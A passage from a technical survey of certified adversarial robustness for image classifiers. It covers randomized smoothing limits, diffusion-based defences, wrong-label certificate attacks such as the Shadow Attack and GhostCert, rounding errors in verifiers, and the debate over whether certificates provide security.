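The later evaluation cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) controlled the defence's randomness and lowered the l-infinity figure to 16.8%. Each of the two re-evaluations accounts for almost half of the total fall of about 54 points. The meaning of the last figure depends on what the attacker is allowed to know, because an attacker who knows the random draw in advance has an easier task than one who must choose the perturbation first. Low accuracy against the better-informed attacker shows how much the defence relies on keeping its noise secret, but it may underestimate the robustness against an attacker who can't see the draw.

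This history matters for the Robust Diffusion Classifier because Chen and colleagues describe its likelihood step as a new kind of purification, and more than half of its 75.67% robust accuracy depends on that step. They ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with gradients suited to the defence. The low variance of these gradients is good evidence that the defence doesn't merely hide them, as many purification methods had done.

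The 75.67% figure depends on which attacks were tried, as do more recent results such as those in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). A better attack could lower any of these figures, but it could not lower APNDC's certified 70.7% at l2 radius 0.5, as long as the program implements the proof correctly and the statistical limits hold.

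## Failures that a correct certificate allows

A sound certificate rules out every attack inside its perturbation set. An attacker can still succeed with a change outside the set, and the certified label may be wrong. The program that computes the radius can also make rounding errors that the proof ignores. None of these failures contradicts the theorem, and each needs its own check.

### Changes outside the ball

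The largest l2 radius reported for APNDC on CIFAR-10 is 1.0. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an l2 distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Adding a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to a black background gives a distance of $\sqrt{75}\approx8.7$. Moving a stroke 20 pixels high sideways by one pixel, as in an earlier example, gives 6.3, and rotating a whole image slightly moves many such edges at once. A person would still recognise the object after any of these changes, but they are all too large for the certificate to cover.

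*Position* makes the same point about rotations and translations, which the usual norm-based sets are unlikely to cover. It adds that an attacker may use a different norm from the one in the proof.

One can check whether a certificate covers the changes a system is likely to meet by applying them to sample images and measuring the size of each change in the certificate's norm. If most are larger than the certified radius, the certificate does not cover them, and the system needs direct attack tests or a proof designed for that kind of change.

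### Why smoothing covers so little in the l-infinity norm

For randomized smoothing, the mismatch between norms gets worse as images get larger. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that changing the type of noise does not solve this if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the $d$ input values.

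The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of its $d$ input values. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each value typically moves the sum by $\sigma\sqrt d$, because positive and negative draws partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ moves the sum by $\epsilon d$, so an $\epsilon$ of only $\sigma/\sqrt d$ matches the typical effect of the noise. A certificate based on vote shares alone must also hold for this classifier, so its l-infinity radius can't be much larger than $\sigma/\sqrt d$.

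The theorem covers every norm $\ell_p$. If the two most frequent labels have probabilities $p_1\ge\tfrac12$ and $p_2$, and the noise is symmetric and continuous, the largest radius that any such certificate can give is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\,d^{1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

The factor of $d$ drops out for the l2 norm and becomes $\sqrt d$ for l-infinity. Converting the standard Gaussian certificate from l2 to l-infinity also divides the radius by $\sqrt d$, so other noise can improve on that radius only by a factor that doesn't depend on $d$. The table applies these results to $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.01$, for which the l2 radius is 1.16.

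| Quantity | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input values $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| $\sqrt d$ | 55.4 | 388 |
| l-infinity radius with Gaussian noise | 5.4/255 | 0.76/255 |
| Upper limit for any noise covered by the theorem | 16.3/255 | 2.3/255 |
| l2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, the l-infinity radius certified with Gaussian noise is smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Certifying a change of 8/255 per pixel with 10,000 votes would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.8 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Uniform noise does even worse, although it seems suited to l-infinity attacks. Kumar and colleagues showed that its l-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to $1/d$ rather than $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

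Larger images tolerate more noise, which might make up for the loss. If $\sigma$ could grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$ while the vote shares stayed the same, the l-infinity radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this by comparing the same CIFAR-10 images at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. At $\sigma=0.12$, the classifiers were so much more accurate on the larger images that even the l-infinity radii grew. But real high-resolution datasets usually pose harder tasks. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, the l2 radius of the median image barely increased, so the l-infinity radius fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

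With Gaussian noise, the limit on the l2 radius is about $5\sigma$ at any image size, but later work sometimes concludes that l2 radii also shrink as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) draws this conclusion from a limit that contains the factor $5/\sqrt d$. The other factor in that limit is the radius of a ball that contains the top label's share of the noise. For Gaussian noise this radius grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the $\sqrt d$ terms cancel.

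The theorem does not apply to methods that use more information than the vote shares or smooth in a different space. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the input into a low-dimensional space and smooths there, which removes features that carry little information about the data but could be exploited by an attacker. The theorem also does not apply to interval certificates such as CIVET's, because they bound l-infinity changes directly.

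### Certificates for the wrong label

A certified radius is the distance within which the label cannot change, whether or not it is right. *Position* illustrates this with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with a vote share of 75%. At $\sigma=0.5$, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten certificates would be for the wrong label.

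Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the model classifies correctly, but it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have. An attacker can therefore move an image far beyond its certified radius, into a region where the classifier consistently gives a wrong label. The system then issues a valid certificate for that label.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) demonstrated this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack. The attack favours smooth changes that preserve the colour balance, so the result looks like a soft shadow or a patch of light, and it doesn't limit the length of the change. It also favours changes for which the classifier keeps giving the wrong label when the smoothing noise is added. The table gives mean certified radii for smoothed classifiers.

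| Data | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger radii on average than the labels of clean images, so rejecting inputs with a small radius would not have stopped the attack. The paper claims the same for ImageNet, but its figures show the opposite at the two higher noise levels. The attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, which may have weakened it.

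An attacker can also obtain interval certificates for wrong labels. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines intervals with linear relaxations. At l-infinity radius 8/255, the smaller networks gave certified wrong labels to an average of 33% of attacked images, and certified correct labels to only 28% of clean images.

The Shadow Attack needs large changes to an image. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller changes would work. Their attack, GhostCert, limits the l2 norm of the change and alters only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, following the outlines of objects. They tested it on ImageNet with l2 norms from 2 to 10 against a smoothed ResNet-50, a smoothed ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and DensePure with BEiT,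 using 100 correctly certified images for each model and noise level.

At $\sigma=0.25$, GhostCert made the ensemble misclassify nearly all the images, while the Shadow Attack did so for about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded against the ensemble over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. Against DensePure, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the length allowed. Vo and colleagues still judged DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

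In one example, the clean photograph has a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of length 4, the photograph gets a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. That radius is the maximum that 1,000 votes can give at $\sigma=0.5$, so the classifier probably gave every noisy copy the wrong label. On the same photograph, the Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14.

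A change of length 4 is ten times the certified radius, but it can still be hard to see. If it is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, each value changes by $4/388\approx0.010$, or fewer than three brightness steps. GhostCert concentrates the change on part of the image, so the steps there are larger. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but its user study only compared GhostCert's images with the Shadow Attack's. Participants judged GhostCert's more natural in 58% to 74% of choices, which does not show that they would fail to notice the change.

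The attack can also make the system give no answer. With a length of only 2, GhostCert rarely obtained a certificate for its chosen class from the single network at $\sigma=0.5$, but the network abstained on 84% of the images.

Certificates place some limits on these attacks. Suppose an image has certified radius $r$ for one label and its altered version has certified radius $r'$ for another. The two balls cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. The change must therefore be at least $r+r'$ long. In the example above, this is 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, well below the actual length of 4. A system that accepts only inputs with a radius of at least $R$ forces the attacker to make a change of at least $r+R$, but it can't detect a longer one.

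An evaluator can check for this failure by running this kind of attack with perturbations larger than the certified radius and counting how many wrongly labelled images pass the system's acceptance rule. Vo and colleagues did not try this on a diffusion classifier. APNDC's certificate comes from the same smoothing theorem, so it does not rule out the attack, but nobody has measured how large a perturbation the attack would need. None of the certificates described so far limits how far an attacker can raise the likelihood of a foreign input, so they do not guarantee that a likelihood threshold would reject one.

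### Rounding errors in the program

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but programs round numbers. If rounding makes the computed radius too large, the classifier may give a different label to an image just inside it.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs within the certified radius that change the classifier's label. They began with linear classifiers, whose exact certified radius is the distance to a flat boundary. They moved an input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. No input within an exact certified radius should change the label, but they found one that did for about half of the random high-dimensional classifiers they tested.

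Much of this success came from rounding in the measured length of the change rather than in the certificate. When only changes whose true length lay within the radius were counted, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23.24% with the ordinary measurement and 0.16% with the strict one.

Neural network verifiers also failed tests on MNIST. For each image, the test found a perturbed version with a different label and checked whether the verifier would certify a radius equal to the length of that change. A sound verifier must reject that radius. The solver-based verifier wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671 cases (15.83%) for an ordinarily trained network. β-CROWN, which propagates bounds, approved 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) for a tiny two-class network. For randomized smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11%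 of images, far above the 0.1% error rate that the procedure allows. All these tests measured length in the ordinary way, so the rates under a strict measurement may be much lower.

Many of these errors are tiny. In one MNIST example, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. An attacker who must submit an ordinary image file can rarely use such an error, because pixels can change only in whole steps, and so the possible l2 lengths of a change near 0.5 are about 0.000015 apart. But the error can grow with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues note that subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius is not a safe repair, since one can easily construct a linear classifier that fails even after the radius is reduced by 0.1.

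Certificates for specially constructed classifiers can be wrong by much more. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an image 0.8 away gets a different label. The paper also uses the same floating-point weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. A buyer should therefore not rely on an untrusted supplier's certificates for a model, even if the certification code follows the published algorithm.

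Both papers offer a fix. Jin and colleagues replace every number in the calculation with an interval that must contain the exact value, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. Interval bound propagation tracks intervals in the same way, but for perturbations instead of rounding errors. The fix reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but Jin and colleagues did not test it on neural networks.

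Voráček and Hein changed the smoothing procedure so that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic for inputs with a limited set of values, such as ordinary image files. Their version needs only a source of fair coin flips. It runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure, so there is little reason to use the usual one for such inputs. The certificates for the image classifiers they tested were very similar to the usual ones, which suggests that rounding had caused little harm in those models.

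### Perturbation sets made by a generative model

Rotations, shadows and bad weather don't fit into a ball around the pixels, but a generative model can learn to produce them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used a conditional VAE for this. Its decoder $g$ takes an image $x$ and a latent variable $z$ and returns an altered version of the image. The perturbation set is then

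$$\{\,g(x,z):\|z\|_2\le\rho\,\}$$

A short move in a generative model's latent space can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so a set defined by such moves can include realistic changes without including every other change of the same size in pixel space. Wong and Kolter learned such a set from common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. In three tests against the learned set, a classifier trained to resist l-infinity attacks had robust accuracy between 23.6% and 60.2%, so its robustness to small pixel changes only partly extended to these corruptions.

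The smoothing theorem can turn such a set into a certificate, because it also applies to a generator followed by a classifier. If the program adds Gaussian noise to the latent variable and takes a vote over the labels of the generated images, the usual formula gives a radius in latent space. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose the class from those attributes.

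They also certified changes to the attributes themselves. Their generator has an internal layer that records whether each attribute is present, and the program flips each one at random with probability $\rho$ before generating an image. The certificate gives the number of deliberate flips that cannot change the winning label. For example, if $\rho=0.1$, one deliberate flip makes any random outcome at most nine times as likely, so a 5% share of wrong votes can rise to at most 45%, which is not enough to win. With two deliberate flips the factor is 81, so the share of wrong votes must start below about 0.6%.

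On images of 200 bird species, an ordinary ResNet-50 generally had larger certified radii in the latent space than the concept bottleneck model, and higher accuracy. On a ten-class dataset, both models had 100% accuracy and nearly identical radii at every noise level. Such a tie is weak evidence about which model is more robust, because unanimous votes give both models the same maximum radius.

These certificates cover only images that the generator can produce. A real photograph usually differs slightly from the closest such image, so the proof does not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their tests do not replace evaluations with pixel perturbations. They also kept only generated images on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared prediction as the correct label. An error made by both classifiers would therefore count as a correct, certified answer.

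The generator can also produce images that no longer belong to the original class. For example, changing several attributes of a bird may turn it into a different species, and a classifier that keeps its label would then be wrong. The learned set therefore needs to be tested for both problems. One test measures how closely the generator can reproduce real examples of the change, held out of training, within the allowed latent radius. In the other, people check whether images from the edge of the set still belong to the original class.

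### The dispute over certification and security

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* argues that current certificates may provide "security theater" instead of protection. Its main concern is how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably safe may neglect other defences, even though a certificate cannot reveal whether someone has already altered the input. The paper concludes that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information.

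*Position* also argues that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees the certified radius knows that no change smaller than the radius will work and can search beyond it. *Position* therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) had already argued that certificates can lead to better adversarial examples.

The paper also recommends changes to how researchers report results. A radius of 2 means little unless the user knows whether any other real images lie within that distance of the input. The paper recommends that researchers state the memory, time and parallel computing a method needs, so that users can compare smoothing with interval methods. It also calls for shared, audited code, as in OpenDP, an open project for privacy software.

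*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the case for certification. It came out two years earlier, so it does not answer these points directly. It treats robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for models used where security is critical, because a model that fails on tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. The paper also argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the previous defence, and that accuracy, robustness and provability may not be fundamentally in conflict.

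The repeated downgrading of DiffPure, described earlier, supports the argument about the cycle. Defenders can also answer the concern about helping attackers, because publishing a radius may save an attacker some searching but does not create adversarial examples or make the classifier's label less stable inside the radius.

*Position* accepts that partial protection is better than none, but considers a false sense of security the likelier result. It also accepts that the guarantee holds if the attacker is limited to the certified set. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can know the attacker's limits. The power of a hostile transmitter may limit an attack on a radio receiver, and CIVET's wireless certificates use a comparable limit on signal amplitude. When strangers upload photographs, however, nothing keeps their changes within an l2 length of 0.5. The critics are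 right that a certificate cannot be the main defence in that case, though it can still show that the model does not fail on the smallest changes.
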